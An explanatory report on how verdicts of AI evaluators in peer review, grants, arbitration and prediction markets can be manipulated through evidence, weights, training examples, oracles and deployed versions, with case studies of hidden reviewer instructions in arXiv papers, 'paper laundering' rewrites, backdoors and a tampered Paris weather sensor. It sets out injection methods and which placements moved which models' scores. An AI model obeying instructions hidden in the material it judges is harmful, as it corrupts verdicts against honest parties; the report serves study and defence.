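# Attacks on the organisation around an AI evaluator: evidence, weights, training examples, oracles, versions and control

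## What surrounds an AI evaluator, and who can change its verdict

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people, projects, claims or other models. Institutions use or plan to use such models to review scientific papers, arbitrate disputes, settle bets on prediction markets, award grants and assess tenders. The model works inside an organisation, where other people supply the documents it reads, set its criteria, choose the past cases it learns from, rule on disputed facts and decide which copy of the software runs. An attack route is one of these parts, outside the model's own judgement, through which someone can change a verdict.

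How much the model decides varies between organisations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, that wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers but gave no scores or recommendations. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, but a human must issue the award. At Kalshi, a US prediction market, two staff members each determine an outcome and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model checks their answers against its own, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, plans a trial on past applications to compare an AI's conclusions with the decisions people made. An Indian vendor claims in The Tribune's *Valiance Solutions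 Launches Tender Intelligence, an Enterprise SaaS for Government Procurement* that its tender software has processed more than 16,000 bids at a state oil company.

Having a person sign off on the AI evaluator's verdict protects less than it seems to, because that person usually reads the same evidence as the model and applies the same criteria.

### Impartiality as a test

An evaluator is impartial if it gives the same verdict on the same evidence, whoever the parties are. Anyone with access to the model can test this by swapping the names, leaving every other word unchanged, running the case again and comparing the verdicts. When two applicants compete, the same application must win after their names are swapped.

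Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran this kind of test on eleven language models in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They built short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and sentencing, changed one feature that should not affect the decision, and measured how often the decision flipped. Swapping names and other demographic markers flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Swapping credentials, such as a famous university for an ordinary one, flipped 5.8%, and 22.6% in the finance cases.

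These figures need a baseline, because models also change their answers after meaningless edits. When Basu and Chakraborty altered only punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. Swapping names flipped a smaller share, so the experiment does not show whether names have a small effect or none. In practice, an evaluator passes if swapping names causes no more flips than meaningless edits do.

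### The verdict as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of attacks on such models, write an AI judge as a function of the samples before it, its context and its parameters. Their "context" takes in instructions, criteria and examples together. Different people control these things, so it helps to pull them apart and to add the source that settles disputed facts:

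*V* = *f*(*e*, *w*, *θ*, *p*, *o*)

*V* is the verdict, and the five inputs are:

- *e*, the evidence: everything the evaluator receives about the case.
- *w*, the evaluation weights: the numbers or instructions that say how much each criterion counts.
- *θ*, the model parameters: the learned numbers inside the model. Engineers often call these "weights" too, which invites confusion with *w*.
- *p*, the prompt: the written instructions that the model receives along with the evidence.
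- *o*, the answer of the oracle: the source or procedure that the parties accept as settling what is true. The term comes from blockchain systems, whose programs cannot look up outside facts for themselves, as Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains.

Impartiality means that *f*(σ(*e*), *w*, *θ*, *p*, *o*) = *f*(*e*, *w*, *θ*, *p*, *o*), where σ swaps the parties' names and changes nothing else. Both sides contain the same weights, the same answer from the oracle and the same evidence apart from the names, so the equation can hold even when the evidence is false.

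An imaginary fund pays for river restoration. Its evaluator marks each application from 0 to 10 for benefit to the river, feasibility and local support, and the fund weights these marks 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A village association earns 8, 7 and 4, for a total of 6.9. An angling club earns 6, 6 and 9, for a total of 6.6, so the association wins. If someone moves 0.1 of the weight from benefit to the river to local support, the association drops to 6.5, the club rises to 6.9, and the club wins. The club also wins if someone leaves the weights alone but plants a false water reading that makes the association's plan look harder to carry out, lowering its feasibility mark from 7 to 5 and its total to 6.3. In each case, swapping the applicants' names would not change which file comes first. The function is therefore impartial throughout, but the changes to its weights and evidence make the last two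 verdicts partial.

Experiments show the same thing with real models, where the criteria are sentences and the effect of an edit is harder to see. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ding and others, who changed only the wording of a judge's scoring rubric. The judge's accuracy fell by up to 27.9% on one set of tasks, which asked it to pick the less harmful answer, but it still performed well on its standard benchmark. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the original.

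A false oracle may not reliably change the verdict. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), thirteen models graded the same answers twice, first against the original reference answers and then against swapped ones. The models applied the swapped references less accurately because they often relied on prior knowledge, and in the worst published pairings accuracy fell by more than half. This reliance gives some protection against a planted falsehood, but a model that ignores a false reference may also ignore a true correction.

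### One application through a small fund

The village association wants 40,000 euros to replant a river bank. Suppose a board owns the fund, four employees run it, and an outside company supplies the model.

Much of the verdict depends on choices made before the association writes its application. The board chooses the criteria and the evaluation weights, and an employee types them into a file, so either can alter them. Employees then pick thirty old applications, already marked by a panel of experts, to serve as training examples, which are judged cases used to train or calibrate the evaluator. Deep Funding, a scheme for sharing out money among software projects, uses human jurors' comparisons in this way. Whoever picks the cases or gives the marks can change which projects the model rates highly. They can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a chosen signal is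 present, such as an odd phrase in the application. Without the signal the model behaves normally, so a name-swap test will miss the backdoor unless the signal is part of a name.

Then the association submits its form. Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) describes three layers in a real evaluation: formal eligibility, such as deadlines and mandatory forms; interpretative compliance, where someone must judge whether a project fits rules that leave room for interpretation; and merit. The association controls its own text at every layer, but its wording can do little about a missed deadline. Wording has more influence in the second layer and the most in the third.

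To judge merit, the evaluator also needs readings of how polluted the river is. The fund buys these from a monitoring company, which is a data provider, meaning a third party whose readings, records or reports serve as evidence. A technician who moves a probe a hundred metres upstream can change the reading without leaving a trace in the fund's own files.

The association has held a grant before, and applicants lose points if their last project missed its target. An inspector's report settles whether it did, so the inspector is the oracle here. Prediction markets have tried other designs, and the person to influence is different in each. Kota describes automated feeds that combine answers from many computers, a company's own staff checking official sources, and votes among token holders when someone disputes an answer.

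The deployed version of the evaluator is the exact set of parameters, prompt, settings and software that produces the verdict. Both the model company and the employee with the right password can change it, and the fund may not notice. Many organisations cannot see which models their tools run on, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*. Reviewers may also use an AI evaluator that the organisation running the process never chose. The EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a Polish company alleged that outside experts had used third-party AI systems in judging its funding bid, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*.

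One defence is to fix the version in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If the fund publishes the hashes of its model file and prompt before the call opens, anyone who later receives the files can check that they are the same ones. Matching hashes do not prove that the fund ran those files. Proving that requires attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or software of what ran.

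In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes a similar commitment for bets, recording the model version and the prompt on a blockchain when the contract opens. He writes that such a judge "can't be bribed", but concedes that someone could plant stories in the news sources it reads or poison its training data, and that people would still have to decide which models to trust and when to update them. In the notation above, his proposal fixes *θ* and *p*, along with any weights in the prompt, and leaves *e* and *o* exposed.

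The board approves the ranking, and the association loses and appeals. If the appeal panel runs the same version on the same evidence, it will most likely get the same verdict. The panel needs the power to question the readings, the weights and the inspector, and the board decides whether it has that power. The board has governance control, which is the power to appoint, instruct, change, audit or switch off the evaluator. Albania raised the question of who holds this control at a national level in 2025, when it gave an AI system, Diella, a minister's title and responsibility for tenders.

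An appeal against human reviewers can draw on several opinions. In September 2026 the appeals board of the Croatian Science Foundation found cases where reviewers' average marks still differed by six or more points after an attempt to reconcile them, and it saw grounds to suspect that reviewers had written reviews with AI tools, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. A single run of a model produces no such disagreement for an appeals board to examine. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that when the Estonian Research Council announced a test of AI evaluation, Mari Moora of the University of Tartu asked how an applicant could meaningfully challenge the result.

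### Four kinds of attacker

Outsiders have no account or contract. They can submit text, publish it where the evaluator or its developers will find it, or physically access an unguarded instrument. Applicants count as outsiders because they can reach the evaluator only through the application form.

A supplier has access to one component because the organisation buys it or accepts it as a gift. OpenAI, which has its own interests in AI research, donated the computing credits for the AAAI-26 reviews. Moora asked whether the Estonian test would process applications on an outside provider's platform. *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l'intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics* (Larouche and Lunardi, 2026) lists dependence on the supplier among the legal questions for public bodies that buy AI.

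Insiders work for the organisation and can edit files. Owners may have no password, but they can tell an insider what to do and replace one who refuses.

Better access makes for stronger attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues cite tests by Maloyan and Namiot in which attacks on the evaluation pipeline itself succeeded more often, by 15 percentage points on average, than attacks hidden in the submitted text. In the river fund, access looks like this:

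| Route | Who has access already | How others could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Data providers | The monitoring company (supplier) | An outsider tampers with the probe; an employee edits the readings after they arrive |
| Evaluation weights | The board (owner) and the employee who keeps the file (insider) | An outsider bribes the employee |
| Training examples | The employees who pick the cases (insiders) and the experts who mark them (suppliers) | An outsider plants text online that the model company later collects |
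| Oracle | The inspector (supplier) | An applicant misleads the inspector; the board appoints a friendlier one |
| Deployed version | The model company (supplier) and the employee with the password (insider) | An outsider steals the password; the board orders a change |
| Governance control | The board (owner) | An outsider wins seats on the board or pressures those who hold them |

### Attack, error and bias

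In a deliberate attack, someone alters part of the system to change a verdict, and either lacks the authority to do so or hides the change. Setting criteria is an owner's job, so for owners the question is whether the change is hidden. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that the White House is exploring AI to identify grants out of line with the administration's priorities. Its budget director, Russell Vought, told a congressional hearing that agency officials would still make the decisions and that every administration aligns spending with its own objectives. An owner who announces new weights before a call opens is making policy, but changing them after reading the applications, or publishing one set and using another, is an attack on the evaluator.

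An AI evaluator can make mistakes without being attacked. Kota put 1,189 settled Kalshi questions to three models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The best way of combining their answers was right 83.43% of the time, which leaves about 197 wrong verdicts. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, so a second model is a weaker check than it appears. This error rate itself depends on an oracle, because Kota counts Kalshi's own rulings as the truth, and oracles can also be wrong. Hall describes a market on the end of a US government shutdown that paid out according to the date on a federal website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

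Bias in a model's parameters can favour people who have done nothing to earn or seek it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how models rate an applicant's suitability for leadership when the text offers little evidence. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave higher scores to an applicant who had exactly the same name as a public figure, but sharing only the surname had no reliable effect. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a passing mention of a meeting at an airport also raised the score. An applicant who adds such a mention on purpose is using the bias to attack the evaluator.

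Basu and Chakraborty tried a remedy for this kind of bias in which the model only extracts facts from the file and a fixed rubric turns them into a decision. It reduced flips by a median of 49% across nine models, though GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. The remedy also moves much of the decision from the model's parameters, which few people can edit, to a rubric that an employee can quickly rewrite.

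## Evidence from the people being judged: AI review of scientific papers

The person being judged usually writes most of what an AI evaluator reads. Scientific publishing offers a good record of how people abuse this position, because many authors post their manuscripts publicly and some conferences publish their reviews.

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where scientists share papers, often before peer review. The instructions were in white text or microscopic type, so a person looking at the page would not see them, but a language model would read them with the rest of the paper. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers by searching arXiv for phrases typical of the instructions. Ten contained instructions to give a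 positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a template for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many used identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied the text from one another.

Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature also found 18 papers related to computer science that contained hidden instructions, and that their authors claimed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. The true number is probably higher. An author can hide an instruction in the version submitted to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly, so the searches caught only papers that still contained one.

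Universities disagreed about whether the authors had done anything wrong. According to The Decoder (2025), a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. On that view, the instruction is a trap for reviewers who break the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would contain something neutral or absurd, such as an order to review a different paper, whereas these instructions consistently favoured the author. He calls the practice "questionable" rather than outright misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied the text naively.

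ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, was stricter. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the organisers called such instructions scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden their reviewers to use language models. They compared the authors to someone offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one.

### Where AI reviews papers

Hidden instructions can only work if a model reads the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists the official uses of AI in peer review at large AI conferences. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. In 2026, ICLR used language models to screen papers before review. At AAAI-26, senior committee members could read the AI reviews when they decided which papers went forward. Only 13.8% of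 the committee members Biswas and colleagues surveyed said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Two conferences are running experiments on AI review in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a language model or with structured assistance. The senior researchers who oversee the reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing which method produced them. EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have answered the human reviewers, and does not use the AI reviews in the decision.

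Reviewers who use AI on their own initiative influence scores more directly. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI. Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews of the conference's 19,490 papers. A text classifier had labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as AI-generated. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% permitted limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

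### Three kinds of bad evidence

An author can corrupt the evidence by writing instructions to the model, choosing wording the model tends to rate highly, or making false claims.

Instructions in a paper can work because a language model receives its prompt and the paper as one run of text, and may mistake a sentence in the paper for an order. In the notation introduced earlier, the author writes something in *e*, the evidence, that acts as if it belonged to *p*, the prompt. Tailored wording instead exploits preferences that the model acquired in training, which are stored in its parameters, *θ*. False facts require no weakness in the model, since even a perfect judge of papers would accept a false result that was plausible and well presented.

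### How well hidden instructions work

The early evidence is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found on arXiv and could not show that it had any effect. The model listed weaknesses despite being instructed not to, and it praised the paper just as highly without the instruction. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, hid instructions in 100 computer science papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web interfaces, as a reviewer would. The models followed the instructions 78% of the time.

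Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues reported a more systematic test in *This is an Excellent Paper*, which the Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School published in April 2026. They had models mark 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 2 on five criteria, for a total out of 10. The models marked each paper without any inserted instruction, and then with six versions of an instruction that demanded full marks. The instruction ranged from a single sentence to a long paragraph and appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The team repeated each run ten times, for roughly 40,000 trials.

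Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were frontier models at the time, and the instructions raised their scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed and GPT-5.2's changed very little. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable. A long instruction at the beginning or in the middle of a paper raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, though one at the end had no effect. The scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and long instructions at the end had the most effect. A fund that picks a small model to save money may therefore get a much weaker defence.

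Torrielli's 78% and the small effects at Wharton can be reconciled because the two studies measured different things. Torrielli counted how often a model followed an instruction, and some of his instructions told it to refuse to write a review. Wanjura and colleagues measured marks on a fixed rubric, which an instruction may influence less than a free-form review. They also tested only simple, plainly worded instructions, so their results do not show how well the same models would resist a determined attacker.

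Models that resisted an instruction almost never mentioned it. Frontier models did so in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, did so in 0.1%. An organisation that relies on a robust model will get roughly the right score but will rarely learn that the author tried to cheat.

Conference organisers have since used the same technique on their own reviewers. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models, and hid instructions in every submitted paper telling language models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers to the conference broke the rules on AI use. The organisers rejected those reviewers' 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without review. Hidden text can evidently still steer the chatbots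 people use, at least when the instruction is as harmless as including a particular phrase. Nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the text.

The trap can harm honest authors. NeurIPS set a similar one in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who noticed the text and did not contact them may have marked the paper down.

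### Papers rewritten to suit the reviewer

Baumann and colleagues tested whether an author could gain from wording alone. They picked 60 papers at random from ICLR 2026 and had AI reviewers assess them. They then gave a language model each paper and its AI review, asked it to rewrite the paper, and submitted the new version to the AI reviewers. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the result. The team calls this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents a paper.

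They tested the rewriting with four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), 24 combinations in all. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's. Scores from the GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's, which fits earlier findings that models prefer text from their own family.

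This gain is larger than the quarter of a mark that a forbidden instruction added to the scores frontier models gave in the Wharton results, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers, scales and models. Still, an author who wants a better score from a strong model may do as well by rewriting the paper, which no conference prohibits, as by hiding an instruction in it.

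The higher scores could be deserved if the rewriting made the papers clearer. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability, but argue that these rewrites served the AI reviewer's preferences and added no substance. Their count of changed words partly supports this. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", neither of which makes a paper much easier to read. However, one of the four prompts told the rewriting model to try to manipulate the reviewer, and some rewrites made false claims by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support.

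Flattery can also work on a human reviewer, but it may not work on the next one. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out when several people review a paper, while AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In their data, scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores, and in the experiment one method of rewriting worked on all three reviewing models. On the 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had both kinds of review, human scores also predicted the final decision better than AI scores did.

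If many authors rewrite their papers this way, the papers will start to sound alike. The 60 papers became 6.5% more similar to one another on a standard measure of text similarity. An AI evaluator would then have less information to tell them apart.

### Why false facts are hardest to catch

Suppose one team runs an experiment, another invents exactly the same results, and both write the same paper word for word. The evidence *e* is identical, so *f* returns the same verdict for both, whatever the parameters and the prompt. A better model would not help, because only information from outside the file could distinguish the honest paper from the forged one.

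Real forgers make mistakes, and a good evaluator can catch some of them. Biswas and colleagues made 783 copies of papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, planted an error in each and ran their review system on them. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on errors of technical correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%).

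These rates probably overstate the system's ability to detect fraud. An error planted in one passage of a sound paper tends to contradict the rest, whereas someone who invents a whole study can make all the numbers consistent. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the BadScientist experiments, in which AI agents wrote papers without running any real experiments. AI reviewers could still rate these papers favourably under controlled conditions.

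Human reviewers who see only the paper face the same difficulty, but they can telephone the laboratory or ask a colleague who has worked there. An AI evaluator can consult only the sources that the organisation connects it to. The AAAI-26 system could run short programs and search the web for published work, which helped it check mathematics and claims of novelty, but it could not use either tool to find out whether anyone had carried out the experiment.

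### Separating the paper from the instructions

Software can remove most hidden text before a model reads the paper. Lin recommends a test that extracts the text stored in the file, reads an image of the page with character recognition, and compares the two versions. White text appears only in the stored version. This test would probably have caught all 18 papers. It should also expose a newer trick that *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* mentions, in which a doctored font displays one character and stores another. It would miss a visible instruction, for example in a language that the human reviewers do not read, or on a web page that the model opens while checking the paper.

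The prompt can offer some further protection by marking where the paper starts and ends and telling the model to treat everything in between as material to assess. Software should also strip out any text that imitates the markers a chat system uses to separate speakers, because Lin reports that instructions wrapped in such markers are more effective. In his own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the prompt explicitly asked for criticism. These measures can still fail, because the model reads the prompt and the paper together and can confuse them.

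Tailored wording is harder to remove, because it is spread through the whole text and much of it is legitimate. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test any AI reviewer on rewritten papers before using it, and to exclude it from acceptance decisions if authors can easily game it. A conference could also rewrite every submission itself, so that nobody gained an advantage. At 25 cents a paper, this would cost about 5,700 dollars for a conference the size of AAAI-26. But the rewriting model would sometimes add claims that the results did not support, and honest authors would then be held responsible for them.

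### Raw data and random checks

An organisation can guard against false facts by requiring the raw data behind a paper: the individual measurements, the code and the instrument logs. An evaluator that can run programs can then recompute the published figures and look for signs of invention, such as duplicated rows or measurements that vary too little. This makes forgery more laborious, because the forger must invent thousands of consistent readings instead of one table. Forgery is still possible, because the raw data come from the same author and are therefore more of *e*. Language models also make such data easier to invent.

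A check is stronger when someone other than the author collects the evidence. An auditor can visit the laboratory, ask for samples or repeat part of the experiment. Doing this for every paper is too expensive, so the organisation has to choose which ones to check. If it chooses at random, authors cannot work out in advance how to avoid being selected.

A small audit is enough to reveal whether forgery is going on. Suppose that 2% of submissions are forged and that the auditor recognises a forgery on meeting one. Each randomly chosen paper is genuine with probability 0.98, so the chance that all *n* papers in the audit are genuine is 0.98^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one forgery is therefore

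1 − 0.98^*n*

For *n* = 149, 0.98^149 is about 0.049, so the auditor has a 95% chance of coming across at least one forgery. This chance is almost the same whether the conference received 5,000 papers or 50,000. An auditor who recognises only half of all forgeries needs to check 299 papers for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

The audit does much less to catch individual forgers. If 2% of the 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 (about 460) had been forged, an audit of 149 papers would have found three forgeries on average. Each forger would have had a 0.65% chance of being audited.

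### Making forgery unprofitable

Whether an audit deters anyone depends on the forger's own odds. Let *q* be the probability of being caught, *L* the penalty and *G* what the forger expects to gain. Forgery does not pay if

*q* × *L* > *G*

With the odds from the AAAI-26 example, the penalty would have to be more than 154 times the gain.

Rejecting the paper falls far short of this. The threat of rejection worked at ICML because the offenders were reviewers, who saved a few hours of work and lost papers that might have been accepted. An author who forges results because the real ones are too weak to publish loses only a paper that would probably have been rejected anyway. Deterring that author requires a penalty beyond rejection, such as a ban on future submissions or a report to their employer. Courts can go further, as a Brazilian labour court did in May 2026 when it sanctioned two lawyers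 for hiding text in a petition to manipulate the court's AI tool, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking*.

Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35% for AI tools that check papers for errors. A warning from such a tool can justify an audit, but it is too unreliable to justify a severe penalty. A conference that banned authors because of a warning alone would punish many honest ones.

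An organisation can also raise *q* without paying for more audits by checking only the submissions that are about to win. Suppose the river fund receives 200 applications for 20 grants of 40,000 euros and can afford ten audits before it pays anyone. The village association has a 20% chance of a grant if it tells the truth and a 50% chance if it invents data about the river bank.

If the fund picks the ten audits from all 200 applications, the association has a 5% chance of being audited. An honest application is worth 8,000 euros on average (20% of 40,000). A forged one is worth 19,000, because the association has to win and also escape the audit (50% × 95% × 40,000). Forging therefore gains the association 11,000 euros on average, and only a penalty above 220,000 would deter it, which is more than most village associations could pay.

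If the fund instead picks the ten from the 20 winners, each winner faces a 50% chance of an audit. Forgery is now worth 10,000 euros (50% × 50% × 40,000), so the gain over honesty shrinks to 2,000. The association gets caught a quarter of the time, because it wins half the time and the fund audits half the winners. A penalty of just over 8,000 euros is therefore enough. The fund learns less about how common forgery is among all applicants, but the same ten audits make forgery much less attractive.

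The calculation assumes that the auditor can find out the truth. To check a claim about the river, the auditor has to compare the application with readings from someone who has no stake in the grant, such as the monitoring company. But someone may have tampered with those readings too.

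## Evidence from a data provider: the Paris temperature sensor and the Ukraine war map

People who stand to gain a lot from a verdict may find it easier to alter a data provider's data than to fool the evaluator, even when the provider itself gains nothing. In April 2026 someone appears to have done this at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where two strange temperature readings decided bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. No AI judge was involved in that case or in the two others described here, which concern a map of the war in Ukraine and an Israeli journalist.

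### Two warm evenings

Polymarket offered daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. According to Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto*, settlement seemed to depend on a single airport sensor belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service. Nobody averaged several stations or checked the result by hand. The price of a share reflects how likely traders think an outcome is, so a share in an outcome with a 20% chance costs about 20 cents. A winning share pays one dollar.

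Early in the evening of 6 April, the sensor's reading rose by about 4°C in twelve minutes, while the surrounding stations stayed near 18°C. Reports of the peak range from 21 to 22.5°C. A trader called Hoaqin, whose account was less than a month old, had bet $735 that the day's maximum would be 21°C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Hoaqin won another $2,200 by betting that the maximum would not be 18°C.

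The second spike, on 15 April, was sharper. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, as The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports. It then fell back to its earlier level. A trader called xX25Xx had bet that 18°C would not be the day's maximum, and made $21,398 from a stake of $119, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of about half a cent a share, so other traders must have thought the day's result was practically certain. The bet also left plenty of room for error, because any maximum clearly above 18°C would win.

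The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets. Each drew more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

### How outsiders noticed

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company, had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings in temperature. His company certifies readings for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather crosses a threshold, so he already had a reason to watch this sensor. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, also flagged the first spike that evening. According to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, people on the association's forum first considered innocent explanations,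 such as user error. After the second spike, they looked at the bets.

A program that checked only whether 21.9°C was possible in April would have accepted the reading. *Fiche climatologique*, the climate sheet for the airport's weather station, gives an average daily maximum of 15.8°C for April and a record of 28.6°C for the month.

The rise was oddly fast, since air rarely warms by five degrees in twelve minutes near or after sunset. A broken thermometer could produce such a jump, but Hallali also saw the humidity fall sharply at about the same time. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. If the station measures humidity with a separate instrument, the fall suggests that something warmed the air around the sensors.

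A warm, dry wind would have the same effect, but it would also reach other stations. An analysis by Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. A heat source beside this one station explains the speed of the spike, the humidity and the absence of a spike at nearby stations.

The station was easy to reach. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), drawing on a visit by Le Monde, describes a one-metre barrier beside a public road, with no camera covering the area. Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes could raise its reading by several degrees. Online rumours claimed that someone had used a hair dryer, which Euronews (2026) described as unverified.

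### Suspicion and proof

After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments but declined to describe them. The offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

Prosecutors in Bobigny, near the airport, handled the case at first. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to the police's cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (ANJ, 2026), a July statement by France's gambling regulator. In it, the regulator still says only that sensors "may have been hacked". The regulator also ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website, and Polymarket (2026) announced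 in August that it was challenging the order. That dispute is about the promotion of unlicensed gambling, so its outcome will not settle what happened to the sensor.

There is strong evidence that something heated the sensor, but much weaker evidence about who did it. Ta Nea reports that, according to Bubblemaps, a trader bought the winning shares shortly before the second spike. NPR adds that xX25Xx's bet was 20 times larger than the account's typical wager and that the account later disappeared. This looks like advance knowledge, but it does not show who was at the sensor, and whoever heated it may not have collected the money. Investigators also have little evidence to work with, because no camera covered the station and, according to ANJ, Polymarket did not verify the identities of its users in France.

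On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris bets on readings from another airport, Le Bourget. Ta Nea, citing the broadcaster BFMTV, reports that Polymarket did not announce the change or reverse the payouts. Traders who had backed 18°C on 15 April therefore lost their money because of a reading that the weather service considered suspect.

### A map and a reporter

In late 2025 a similar suspicion arose over the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that tracks the front line in Ukraine. A betting contract on who controlled territory there named the map as the source that would decide the bet. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* says that someone "allegedly edited" the map to influence the outcome. It does not identify the editor, give the institute's response or say whether anyone reversed the payouts, so the case is weaker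 evidence of an attack than the Paris one. The contract's terms still show how such an attack would work, since anyone able to edit the map could decide the bet without any change in who controlled the territory.

In the third case, an Israeli journalist claims that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, according to The Straits Times.

Gamblers in earlier centuries also targeted instruments, records and people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), by the historian Jamie Pietruska, cites an 1871 report of speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In St. Louis in the 1920s, gamblers altered temperature figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers. Others offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the record.

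The US Weather Bureau responded to the altered figures by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures on it. Today, a digital signature can reveal changes made in transit, because it no longer matches the altered data. Signatures would not protect a map from someone who has permission to edit it. The institute would need a second person to approve each edit, and a public log to show outsiders what had changed and when.

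Neither measure would have helped in Paris, where the thermometer probably worked correctly but someone had probably heated the air around it. Signing the 21.9°C reading would have confirmed that it came from the thermometer, but not that it reflected the weather in the area.

Protecting a reporter is harder. If the contract specified the first published version of the story, and someone kept a copy, bettors would gain nothing by making the reporter change it later. But this rule would also lock in any honest mistake, and bettors could still pressure him before publication.

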